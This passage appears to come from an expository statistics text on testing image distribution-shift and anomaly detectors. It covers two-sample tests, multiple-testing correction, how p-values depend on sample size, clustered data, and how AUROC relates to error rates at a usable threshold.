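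An F-test compares variances, so it would also detect the change in spread. But it assumes the scores are normally distributed, and in the same simulations it rejected true null hypotheses too often at every sample size.

### Comparing each image with its own corrupted copy

A researcher who adds the damage artificially has a clean and a corrupted version of every photograph. The natural quantity to test in this paired design is the change in each photograph's score, which cancels out much of the variation between photographs.

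The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these changes by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For changes of 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the ranks are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the sum for the positive changes is 9 out of a possible 10. The null hypothesis is that the changes are distributed symmetrically around zero. A sign test only counts how many scores went up, and *Choosing statistical test* recommends it when the data show only the direction of each change. A permutation test can also preserve the pairing if it swaps the two labels only within each photograph.

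A paired test can give very strong evidence of an effect that is too small to be useful for detection. Suppose clean scores have a standard deviation of 1, and a slight blur raises a photograph's score by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the increase. The score rises for about 98% of photographs, and a signed-rank test on 100 photographs gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. The AUROC is only 0.53, because the blur changes each score by far less than scores vary between photographs. An unpaired Mann–Whitney test with that AUROC and 100 images in each group would give a p-value of about 0.49.

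The paired result shows that blur affects the score. Treating the pairs as two independent groups gives a wrong p-value, usually too large. But a detector in use receives a photograph without its clean original, so it cannot compute the change in score.

### Tests on predicted classes and feature vectors

Two-sample tests can also use more of a network's output than one anomaly score. A chi-squared test compares how often the network predicts each class. Suppose it labels 100 clean images as 40 dogs, 30 cats and 30 birds, and 100 corrupted ones as 60 dogs, 20 cats and 20 birds. If the underlying proportions were the same, the expected counts would be 50, 25 and 25 in each group. The statistic adds up the squared differences between observed counts O and expected counts E:

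X² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 8

With C classes, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis, as long as the expected counts are not very small. Here the p-value is 0.018. The test misses damage that makes the network less confident without changing the mix of predictions, and damage that makes the network mistake cats for dogs as often as dogs for cats. It can also give a significant result on undamaged inputs if the second group contains more dogs.

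Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole feature vectors, such as the activations of one layer. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The statistic is

MMD² = average k between clean pairs + average k between corrupted pairs − 2 × average k between mixed pairs

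If both groups come from the same distribution, mixed pairs are as similar on average as pairs within a group, and the estimate is close to zero. A permutation test gives the p-value. With a suitable kernel, MMD responds to any difference in the joint distribution of the features, given enough data. The scale σ matters because a poor choice makes all pairs look equally similar or equally different. The standard version is slow for large samples because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size.

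The alternative is to run a KS test on each feature separately. Hagen, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerated Computation of a High Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance*, point out that such one-dimensional tests ignore how features vary together. For example, two features might be unrelated in clean images but always equal in corrupted ones. If each feature's own distribution stays the same, separate KS tests can't detect this change.

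*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures in simulated data streams where the relation between the features and a class label changed. In two of the five families of streams, separate KS tests detected none of the changes, while kernel tests and tests on random combinations of the features detected all of them.

A third approach is to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The researcher splits each group in half, trains the classifier on the first halves and measures its accuracy on the held-out second halves. If the two held-out halves are equal in size and the groups have the same distribution, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a success rate of 50%. An accuracy of 55% on 1,000 held-out inputs has a p-value of about 0.002. The test misses any difference that the classifier fails to learn, and it uses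 half of the data for training.

*Conformal C2ST* (2025), a newer version of the classifier test, replaces the accuracy check with conformal p-values, which depend on how an input's score ranks among reference scores. In tests on blurred, swirled and noisy images from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), it had more power than the ordinary classifier test at every severity, even with a weak classifier.

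### Correcting for many tests

Suppose a researcher runs a KS test on each of a network's ten softmax outputs. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With the Bonferroni correction, the researcher reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the significance level and K is the number of tests. For ten tests and α = 0.05, this threshold is 0.005. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most the sum of the chances for each test, which is K × α/K = α.

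This argument holds however the tests depend on each other, as they do for softmax outputs, which must sum to one. The correction loses some power when the tests overlap. If all K tests were identical, the real false-alarm rate would be α/K rather than α. But the correction is often milder than dividing α by K suggests. For a KS test with 1,000 inputs per group, the distance needed for significance rises from 0.061 with one test to 0.077 with ten, and to 0.108 with 3,072, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image.

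K should include every test that could have led to the same claim. A researcher who tries four anomaly scores on each of five layers, and reports a shift if any result is significant, has run 20 tests. Running Welch's, Mann–Whitney and KS tests on one score and keeping the smallest p-value also needs a correction. An MMD test on a whole feature vector counts as one test, as does a KS test on a score chosen in advance.

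With several corruption types, whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. ImageNet-C has 75 combinations of type and severity, so a score that responded to none would still produce nearly four results with p < 0.05 on average. A claim that the score responds to at least one combination therefore needs the correction, but a claim that it responds to all 75 does not, because every test has to be significant. Repeatedly testing a continuing stream of inputs raises the same problem, which sequential tests are designed to handle.

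### The detection rates in *Failing Loudly*

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) set the pattern for this kind of testing. It compared combinations of representation and test to find which detects a shift in image data from the fewest examples. The main experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Rabanser and colleagues kept the validation images as the reference, altered the test images, and compared samples of 10 to 10,000 images at a significance level of 0.05. They repeated the experiments on five random splits of the data.

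The alterations included:

- Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100
- rotations, translations and zooms at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations calculated to mislead a classifier
- removal of some or all images of one class
- combinations of geometric changes with a changed class mix

Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. Rabanser and colleagues represented each image by its raw pixels, a 32-number summary, or a classifier's softmax output or predicted class. The summaries came from principal components, random projections or autoencoders (networks that compress an image). The researchers compared the numerical representations using either MMD or KS tests with a Bonferroni correction, and the predicted classes using a chi-squared test. They also trained a domain classifier to separate the two samples. They ran MMD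 only up to 1,000 images because it takes so much computation.

The table gives the share of tests that detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts:

| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels, KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Predicted class, chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
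| Domain classifier, binomial | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |

Separate KS tests generally performed about as well as MMD, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues given the heavy correction. KS tests on softmax outputs did best overall, and anyone with a trained classifier already has these outputs. Reducing them to a predicted class lost much of the information. The domain classifier did poorly with 100 images or fewer, which gave it little to train on.

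The averages hide large differences between shifts. With softmax outputs and KS tests, the rates were:

| Shift | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Gaussian noise | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Large Gaussian noise | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small geometric change | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial change | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
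| One class reduced | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Each of these rates comes from 30 tests: two datasets, three affected fractions and five splits. The 0.10 for small noise is three detections out of 30. If every test had a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests were independent, three or more detections would occur 19% of the time with no shift. So even with 10,000 images, there was no clear evidence that the method could detect the weakest noise.

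These rates are for whole samples and do not measure how many damaged images a detector would flag. Rabanser and colleagues say that their framework cannot determine whether any single image is in- or out-of-distribution. At most, it can list the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether a detected shift harms the classifier's accuracy. They used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects, each taken from all around, with views from 0° to 175° as the reference data and views from 180° to 355° as the new data. The tests detected the difference, and correctly found none when the views were randomly mixed. But the classifier was as accurate on the new views as on the old ones, so a user could safely have ignored the shift. The tests even detected a harmless difference between MNIST's own training and test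 images.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest telling harmful shifts from harmless ones by labelling the images that look most typical of the new data and checking the classifier's accuracy on them. Someone has to supply the correct labels, but far fewer than for the whole sample. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) notes that much of the work on shift detection does not look for shifts that affect performance.

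### What later studies changed

Later studies have mostly kept the method of *Failing Loudly* and changed the representation. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) ran the same KS tests with the same correction, but on an inner layer of the classifier. For each class, they measured how far an image's weighted activations were from the average for training images of that class. This gives one number per class, as the softmax output does.

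Average power rose from 24.7% to 40.7% with 100 images, and from 59.2% to 80.4% with 1,000. The gain was largest for blur. When half of the MNIST images had the strongest blur, power with 100 images was 92.4%, compared with 5.3% for softmax outputs. A classifier may assign nearly the same probabilities to a digit after it is blurred, even though its inner activations have clearly changed.

However, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, features from the last layer did slightly worse than softmax outputs, and only those from earlier layers did better. Combining both kinds of features also gave disappointing results, which Arnal and colleagues attribute to the stricter Bonferroni threshold required for twice as many tests.

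Pullu and colleagues reproduced the detection rates of three of the original methods, with mean errors between 0.030 and 0.053. Their results by dataset show how much the representation matters. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, KS tests on raw pixels detected none of the adversarial shifts and MMD detected 7%. In *Failing Loudly*, tests on softmax outputs detected 83%, averaged over both datasets. The difference makes sense because adversarial changes are designed to alter the output while barely altering the pixels.

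Other researchers have changed the test itself. One method trains a neural network to choose the kernel for MMD, so it must split the data, as a classifier test does. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) compared several such methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of images for the same classes. Its own two tests had power close to 100%, higher than any of the other methods. Neither collection has added corruption, so a test this sensitive may report a shift even when both groups of images are clean.

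High detection rates are meaningful only alongside false-alarm rates. Pullu and colleagues also added artificial changes to a shopping company's table of 137.5 million rows. The separate KS tests raised an alarm in every part of the table, changed or unchanged, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate were both 100%. This happened because columns resembling ID numbers differed between the reference and current samples.

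Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested groups of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs from a different collection than the training data. Their detection rate counts only shifted groups, so it cannot reveal a problem of this kind. The rate varied with the test, the network and the type of shift. The Cramér–von Mises test, which resembles KS but sums squared gaps along the whole curve, detected most shifts even with 16 images, while some other tests needed many more. On the same shift, six methods that score one image at a time had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77.

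## Why a very small p-value does not show reliable detection

A two-sample test pools evidence from all its inputs, so some of Almansour and Tonguz's tests could detect a shift from only 16 photographs. For the same reason, the p-value tends to shrink as researchers add inputs, even though no single input becomes easier to classify.

### How the p-value depends on sample size

The effect is easy to calculate for the Mann–Whitney test. Take n clean and n corrupted inputs with no tied scores, and rank all 2n together. If the null hypothesis is true, the ranks of the corrupted inputs are a random draw of n numbers from 1 to 2n, and the sum of such a draw has variance n²(2n + 1)/12. The count U differs from this sum only by a constant, and AUROC is U divided by the n² pairs. Under the null hypothesis, AUROC therefore has mean 0.5 and variance (2n + 1)/(12n²), which gives

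z = (AUROC − 0.5) / √((2n + 1)/(12n²)) ≈ (AUROC − 0.5) · √(6n)

Four times as many inputs double z, while the AUROC stays put apart from random variation. The p-value falls much faster than z rises, because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2). The table gives two-sided p-values from this approximation:

| AUROC | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
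| 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.015 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹³² |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸³ | 10⁻⁸¹⁶ |

The normal approximation is poor this far into the tail, so the smallest p-values are only rough. A p-value of 10⁻¹³² does not indicate better detection than one of 10⁻¹⁴ here, because both come from a score that ranks a corrupted input above a clean one in 60% of pairs.

A p-value without a sample size is therefore almost useless for judging a detector. A p-value of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.95 with 20 inputs per group, 0.70 with 100, 0.56 with 1,000 and 0.52 with 10,000. If a paper gives the p-value and the group sizes but no AUROC, a reader can solve the formula for AUROC to get a fair estimate.

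By the same formula, an AUROC is significant at the 5% level if it differs from 0.5 by at least about 0.8/√n. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, so a researcher who compared the scores of all of them with those of 50,000 corrupted photographs of other scenes would get a significant result from an AUROC of 0.504. With samples this large, almost any score that responds to the corruption at all will pass the test.

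### Two significant results with little separation

Rabanser and colleagues found an example of this in MNIST, whose training and test images are supposed to be a random split of the same data. Their tests detected a shift between the two sets. Many of the images that their domain classifier rated most anomalous were sixes. On average, the training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and better centred. A KS test on the pixels of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 0.05 divided by the 784 pixels in an image.

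Rabanser and colleagues picked out the sixes after seeing the data, which normally makes a p-value too small. But multiplying this one by ten, to allow for the ten digits they might have picked, would not change the conclusion. The difference is real but small. MNIST has 5,918 training sixes and 958 test sixes. If the test used all of them, the p-value corresponds to a KS distance of about 0.12, so a threshold on the brightness of that pixel would flag at most about 12 percentage points more of one set than of the other. They judged the shift harmless to the digit classifier and hardly visible to the eye.

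The second case is Hendrycks and Gimpel's attempt to tell blog words from newspaper words, which had an AUROC of only 0.61. They claim high significance for all their AUROCs, based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test (also called the Mann–Whitney test). The same claim therefore covers both this poor detector and their near-perfect detection of speech recordings with added background noise, where the AUROCs were between 0.98 and 1.00.

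An AUROC of 0.61 reaches p = 0.001 with only about 620 words in total, a page or two of print, if about 14% of them come from blogs, as in the experiment. This follows from the variance of the AUROC under the null hypothesis, which is (n + m + 1)/(12nm) for groups of n and m words. The calculation treats every word as an independent observation, which is doubtful because words from the same article share a subject and an author.

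### Association is weaker than classification

According to the American Statistical Association's statement, introduced in *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), even a tiny effect can be significant with enough data or precise enough measurements, while a large effect can have an unimpressive p-value in a small sample. For example, a perfect ranking of four photographs has a p-value of 0.17.

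Chernoff, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the theoretical error rate for prediction*, put the difference between the two problems formally. They were writing about genetic studies that compare healthy and diseased people, but the argument applies to clean and corrupted inputs too. Let f₀ and f₁ be the distributions of a measurement in the two groups. A significance test asks whether f₀ = f₁. Prediction starts from one observation x and asks which of the two distributions it came from. If both groups are equally common and both kinds of error equally bad, the best rule is to choose the group with the larger f(x), and its error rate is

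θ = ½ Σₓ min(f₀(x), f₁(x))

This minimum error rate equals (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It does not depend on the sample size, so more data can help a researcher find the best rule but cannot lower that rule's error rate.

For two normal distributions with equal spread, the lowest possible error rate is 49% at an AUROC of 0.52 and 43% at an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 50% for a coin toss. So the score with a p-value of 10⁻¹³² would still misclassify more than four in ten inputs, even with the best threshold.

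Genetic studies have found many gene variants with a statistically significant link to a disease, but these variants were disappointing predictors of who would get it. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (Chernoff and colleagues, 2015) explains that significance and prediction depend on different properties of the distributions. One possibility it describes is a variable that matters for only a small share of subjects. A detector might have the same limitation. Suppose a score rises above every clean score for a tenth of corrupted inputs, perhaps those from a camera with a cracked lens, and does not respond to the rest. The AUROC is 0.55, and with 1,000 inputs per group the p-value is about 0.0001. The score is then an excellent detector of cracked lenses but no use for detecting the other 90% of corrupted inputs. A slight increase in every corrupted input's score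 could give the same AUROC and p-value without identifying any input reliably.

The gap also appears when researchers decide which measurements to keep. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) simulated data with a block of ten weakly informative variables. Significance tests selected the block in 87% to 98% of simulations, while a criterion based on how much the variables improved prediction selected it in 32.7%, or in 6% with a stricter cutoff. With more data, the selection rate for the significance tests would approach 100%, because the variables' effect is not exactly zero.

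Medical researchers often report the strength of an association as an odds ratio, which does not grow with the sample. Even this can mislead. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, write the odds ratio of a yes-or-no test in terms of its two rates:

OR = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] × [(1 − FPR) / FPR]

Epidemiologists regard an odds ratio of 3 as strong. One form of oestrogen therapy has an odds ratio of about 3 for cancer of the womb lining. But a test with an odds ratio of 3 and a false positive rate of 10% finds only 25% of cases. To find 80% of them, it would have to flag almost 60% of healthy people.

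For a continuous measurement, Pepe and colleagues use the odds ratio for an increase of two standard deviations. Even when this odds ratio is 16, a threshold with a 10% false positive rate misses more than 40% of cases. In the equal-spread normal model, odds ratios of 3 and 16 correspond to AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.84.

They also give an example with real patients, using two blood markers for pancreatic cancer, CA-19-9 and CA-125. CA-125 was still associated with the disease after accounting for CA-19-9, with a p-value of 0.002. Yet at a false positive rate of 5%, adding CA-125 raised the share of cancers found only from 68% to 71%. Anyone who combines two anomaly scores should likewise compare detection rates with and without the second score at the same false positive rate, because a significant coefficient for the second score does not mean that the combined detector is noticeably better.

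### When the inputs are not independent

The p-values discussed so far were calculated correctly, but they do not show whether a detector is reliable. A p-value can also be wrong. According to the statistical association's statement, a small p-value can cast doubt on the null hypothesis or on the assumptions behind the calculation. For anomaly scores, the assumption most likely to fail is independence. A researcher can easily get thousands of scores from a few photographs by cutting them into crops or repeatedly adding random noise to them, or from a single video by scoring successive frames. Counting such scores as independent observations is a mistake that ecologists call pseudoreplication.

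Suppose a researcher has 20 clean photographs and 20 corrupted photographs of other scenes, and cuts 50 crops from each. That makes 1,000 scores per group. If the AUROC is 0.60, the table above gives a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴. But crops of a brick wall tend to score alike, and so do crops of a clear sky. Let ρ be the correlation between the ranks of two crops from the same photograph. With k crops per photograph, the variance of the AUROC under the null hypothesis is larger than the formula assumes by a factor of about

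1 + (k − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this the design effect. Dividing z by its square root gives a corrected p-value:

| ρ | Corrected z | Corrected p | False alarms of the uncorrected 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 70% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 78% |

The last column gives the chance of a significant result from the uncorrected test when there is no difference. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to see in a plot, raises this chance from 5% to 42%. The AUROC of 0.60 is still a fair estimate, but the researcher has far less evidence for it than the same number of independent crops would provide.

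The strength of correlation varies between real datasets, so researchers have to estimate it from their own scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured its effect in tests of language models, where many questions often refer to the same passage of text. On one reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. That correction would reduce a result with z = 5 and a p-value below one in a million to z = 1.6 and a p-value of about 0.1. The ratio was only 1.10 on another reading test, and 1.88 on a mathematics test with the same 250 questions in several languages, which resembles a set of photographs with several kinds of damage.

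Miller's treatment of repeated answers from a language model also fits repeated noise draws. Suppose a researcher adds noise K times to each of N photographs and averages the scores for each photograph. The variance of the overall mean is

(V_photo + V_noise / K) / N

where V_photo is the variance between photographs and V_noise is the variance between noise draws on one photograph. Increasing K shrinks only the second term. If photographs differ much more than noise draws do, a thousand draws per photograph are hardly better than one.

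Adjacent video frames are an extreme case, since they are often nearly identical. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames per second contain 18,000 frames. If the scores of successive frames have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further frame, those 18,000 frames give about as much information on the mean score as 460 independent ones. Biologists have a similar problem with measurements from neighbouring points in a tissue. *A comparative study of statistical methods for identifying differentially expressed genes* found in simulations that the Wilcoxon test's false-alarm rate was about right when the correlation between neighbours was weak or moderate, but too high when it was strong.

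The design of the comparison also matters, because differences between photographs largely cancel if every photograph contributes equally to the clean and the corrupted group. *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials* simulated therapists who each treated several patients. When each therapist treated equal numbers of patients in both arms, an analysis that ignored the therapists gave false positives at about the intended rate of 5%.

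This reassurance holds only if the damage affects every photograph in much the same way. Compression might raise the scores of detailed scenes and lower those of plain ones, with no effect on average. In simulations of such variation, *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* found false-positive rates of roughly 20% to 50%, and even a very small amount of variation raised the rate to 20%. A researcher who takes many crops from each of 20 photographs still has only 20 measurements of the effect of compression.

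An unbalanced design is riskier. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of medical imaging research, criticizes analyses that include one image segment for each healthy patient but several for each diseased one. A set with one clean version and 75 damaged versions of every photograph is unbalanced in the same way.

### Testing by photograph or by video

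The remedy is to treat the photograph, the video or the camera as the unit of analysis. Statisticians call the related observations from one such source a cluster. If each cluster is entirely clean or entirely corrupted, the simplest method is to average the scores within each cluster and run the Mann–Whitney test on the averages. In the crop example, the test would then compare 20 averages with 20 others. A permutation test can keep the original statistic, such as the AUROC of the single crops, if it shuffles the labels by photograph rather than by crop.

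In a permutation test that reassigns labels to whole videos, the number of videos limits how small the p-value can be. With three clean and three corrupted videos, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1, however many frames the videos have. With one video of each kind, no valid test of this sort exists, because any difference in the scores might come from the scenes.

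If each photograph appears in both groups, the researcher can subtract its average clean score from its average corrupted score and run a signed-rank test on these differences, one per photograph. This test also works when the effect of the damage varies from scene to scene. Alternatively, the researcher can shuffle labels only within clusters. *Accurate and efficient P-values for rank-based independence tests with clustered data* gives the general form of a rank test for this scheme. The shuffling test has a stricter null hypothesis, that the damage has no effect on the scores of any photograph, so rejecting it does not show that scores rise on average.

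Averages are suitable for the test, but not for reporting how well the detector works. The average of 50 crops is much less noisy than a single crop, so an AUROC computed from averages can be far higher than the one a user would see with single inputs. It is better to report the AUROC of single inputs and use the clusters only to estimate its uncertainty.

The cluster bootstrap does this by drawing whole photographs, with all their scores, whereas the ordinary bootstrap draws single scores. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* tested it on simulated blood tests from 100 animals, with six samples from each. When every animal was either infected throughout or healthy throughout, and nearly all the variation was between animals, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true AUROC only 55% of the time. The cluster bootstrap's interval contained it 94% of the time and was 2.4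 times as wide. That ratio matches the square root of the design effect, which is 5.9 for six samples with a correlation of 0.98.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's blog result would probably remain statistically significant after such a correction, but the AUROC would still be 0.61. A design effect of 10 would raise the requirement from 620 words to about 6,200, and they held out about 100,000 words, a tenth of a newspaper collection.

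### When the test is useful

A significance test can rule out chance as a plausible explanation, which is useful when there are few inputs. The AUROC for the ten example images was 0.78, with a p-value of 0.17, so a score unrelated to the damage would give an AUROC at least this far from 0.5, in either direction, about one time in six.

When a fault is rare, the small number of corrupted inputs limits the precision of the AUROC. With m corrupted inputs, its standard error under the null hypothesis is at least 1/√(12m), however many clean inputs there are. For six images from a faulty sensor, this minimum is 0.12, so any AUROC between about 0.27 and 0.73 is compatible with chance. A researcher who gets 0.70 from those six images cannot tell whether the score detects the fault.

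Sometimes the usual null hypothesis is the one of interest. Rabanser and colleagues' test on the sixes showed that MNIST's split was not random, a conclusion that holds even though the difference was small.

### Testing against a minimum useful AUROC

For a detector, a more demanding null hypothesis is that the AUROC is no higher than some minimum useful value A₀. The statistic becomes

z = (AUROC − A₀) / SE

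and only a large positive z counts as evidence. The standard error can't come from the Mann–Whitney formula, because that formula assumes that clean and corrupted scores have the same distribution. DeLong and colleagues' method or the cluster bootstrap can supply it. For planning, *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* uses an approximation by the biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski. With m corrupted and n clean inputs, and a = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function,

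SE² = 0.0099 · exp(−a²/2) · [5a² + 8 + (a² + 8) · m/n] / m

Suppose the minimum AUROC, A₀, is 0.90 and a detector has an AUROC of 0.93 on 100 clean and 100 corrupted inputs. A test against 0.5 gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵. For a test against 0.90, the formula gives a standard error of 0.026, so z is 1.15 and the one-sided p-value is 0.13. The detector is better than chance, but the data don't establish that it meets the minimum. With 1,000 inputs of each kind and the same AUROC, the p-value against 0.90 would be 0.0001. If the true AUROC is 0.93, it would take about 420 inputs of each kind to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

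A larger sample no longer makes a weak detector more likely to pass. If the true AUROC is 0.60, more inputs make it clearer that the AUROC is below 0.90. The test is equivalent to checking whether the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval lies above the minimum, A₀. Reporting the interval lets readers apply their own minimum.

The researcher has to fix A₀ before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always choose a value just low enough for the detector to pass. No single value suits every application. Pepe and colleagues say that how close the true positive rate must be to 1, and the false positive rate to 0, depends on the context. If the user can name an acceptable false positive rate, it is more direct to test whether the true positive rate is high enough at that rate.

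## What a moderate AUROC means at a usable threshold

A detector in use has one threshold, and only the error rates at that threshold affect its user. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would choose. For many uses, only the far left of the ROC curve matters, where the false positive rate is low. For example, a detector that scores 30 video frames per second raises 90 false alarms per minute of clean video at a false positive rate of 5%, and still raises 18 at 1%.

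### From AUROC to a detection rate

In the normal model with equal spread, the separation d determines the whole curve. A threshold t gives FPR = 1 − Φ(t), so t = −Φ⁻¹(FPR). Substituting this into TPR = 1 − Φ(t − d) gives

TPR = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(FPR))

Since AUROC = Φ(d/√2), the separation is d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC). For an AUROC of 0.75, d is 0.954. An FPR of 5% requires a threshold of 1.645, so the TPR is Φ(0.954 − 1.645), or about 24%. The same steps give the rest of the table:

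| AUROC | d | TPR at FPR 5% | TPR at FPR 1% | FPR at TPR 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 10% | 2% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 24% | 8.5% | 76% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 57% | 30% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 83% | 5% |

With an AUROC of 0.75 and an FPR of 5%, the detector misses three out of four corrupted inputs. If its threshold is set to catch 95% of them, it raises false alarms on three quarters of the clean inputs. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of the corrupted inputs at an FPR of 1%. To catch 95% of them at that FPR, a detector would need an AUROC of 0.9975.

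The same gain in AUROC is therefore more useful when the AUROC is already high. Going from 0.60 to 0.75 raises the TPR at an FPR of 1% by about 6 percentage points, while going from 0.95 to 0.99 raises it by 33.

### Two curves with the same area

The table holds only for the normal model with equal spread. Other score distributions with the same AUROC can give very different error rates. Take two detectors:

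- Detector A gives half of the corrupted inputs higher scores than any clean input. It cannot tell the other half from clean inputs.
- Detector B gives half of the clean inputs lower scores than any corrupted input. It cannot tell the other half from corrupted inputs.

The ROC curve of A starts at a TPR of 0.5 and runs straight to (1, 1). The curve of B runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then stays at 1. The area under each is 0.75. Here are some points on both curves, with the normal model for comparison:

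| FPR | TPR of A | TPR of B | TPR in the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 2% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 10% | 24% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% | 83% |
| 90% | 95% | 100% | 99% |

The curves of A and B cross at an FPR of one third. Below that FPR, A catches more corrupted inputs than B (five times as many at an FPR of 5%), and above it B catches more. B would suit someone who wants to certify some inputs as clean, because it can clear half of the clean inputs without letting any corrupted ones through.

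The possible range is even wider than this. Suppose the curve passes through a TPR of y at an FPR of 5%. Since an ROC curve never falls, the area to the right of that point is at least 0.95y, and the area to its left is at most 0.05y. So

0.95y ≤ AUROC ≤ 0.95 + 0.05y

An AUROC of 0.75 is therefore compatible with any TPR from 0% to 79% at this FPR, and an AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with any TPR. The AUROC guarantees a TPR above 0% only when it exceeds 0.95. At an AUROC of 0.99, the TPR must be at least 80%.

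*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports a result close to one of these extremes. It tests the maximum softmax probability as a detector on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The AUROC was 84.1% for images of pure random noise and 82.0% for crops of photographs from another collection. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-100 test images, the detector rejected 33.4% of the crops but only 1.8% of the noise images. Flagging 5% of all images at random would have caught more of the noise. On average, a noise image looked more anomalous than 84% of the CIFAR-100 images, but hardly any noise image looked more anomalous than 95% of them.

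### The two meanings of FPR95

Many papers report FPR95, also written FPR@95TPR, alongside AUROC. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and its meaning depends on which class is positive.

If corrupted inputs are positive, the researcher sets the threshold to catch 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. The last column of the first table shows this value. Many OOD papers, including Liang and colleagues', count in-distribution inputs as positive. They set the threshold to accept 95% of clean inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts. With corruption as the positive class, that number is one minus the TPR at an FPR of 5%.

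Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warned in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that papers were reporting different quantities under one name because they disagreed on which inputs count as positive. They listed the original OpenOOD benchmark among the papers that treat in-distribution inputs as positive, whereas OpenOOD v1.5 treats out-of-distribution inputs as positive.

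Recent papers still differ on which errors they count. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and a welding study, *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), count OOD inputs that the detector accepts. *MorphSNN* (2026) and *What Information Matters?* (2026) count clean inputs that it flags. *What Information Matters?* cites the energy-score paper by Liu and colleagues as a model for its metrics, although that paper treats normal inputs as positive.

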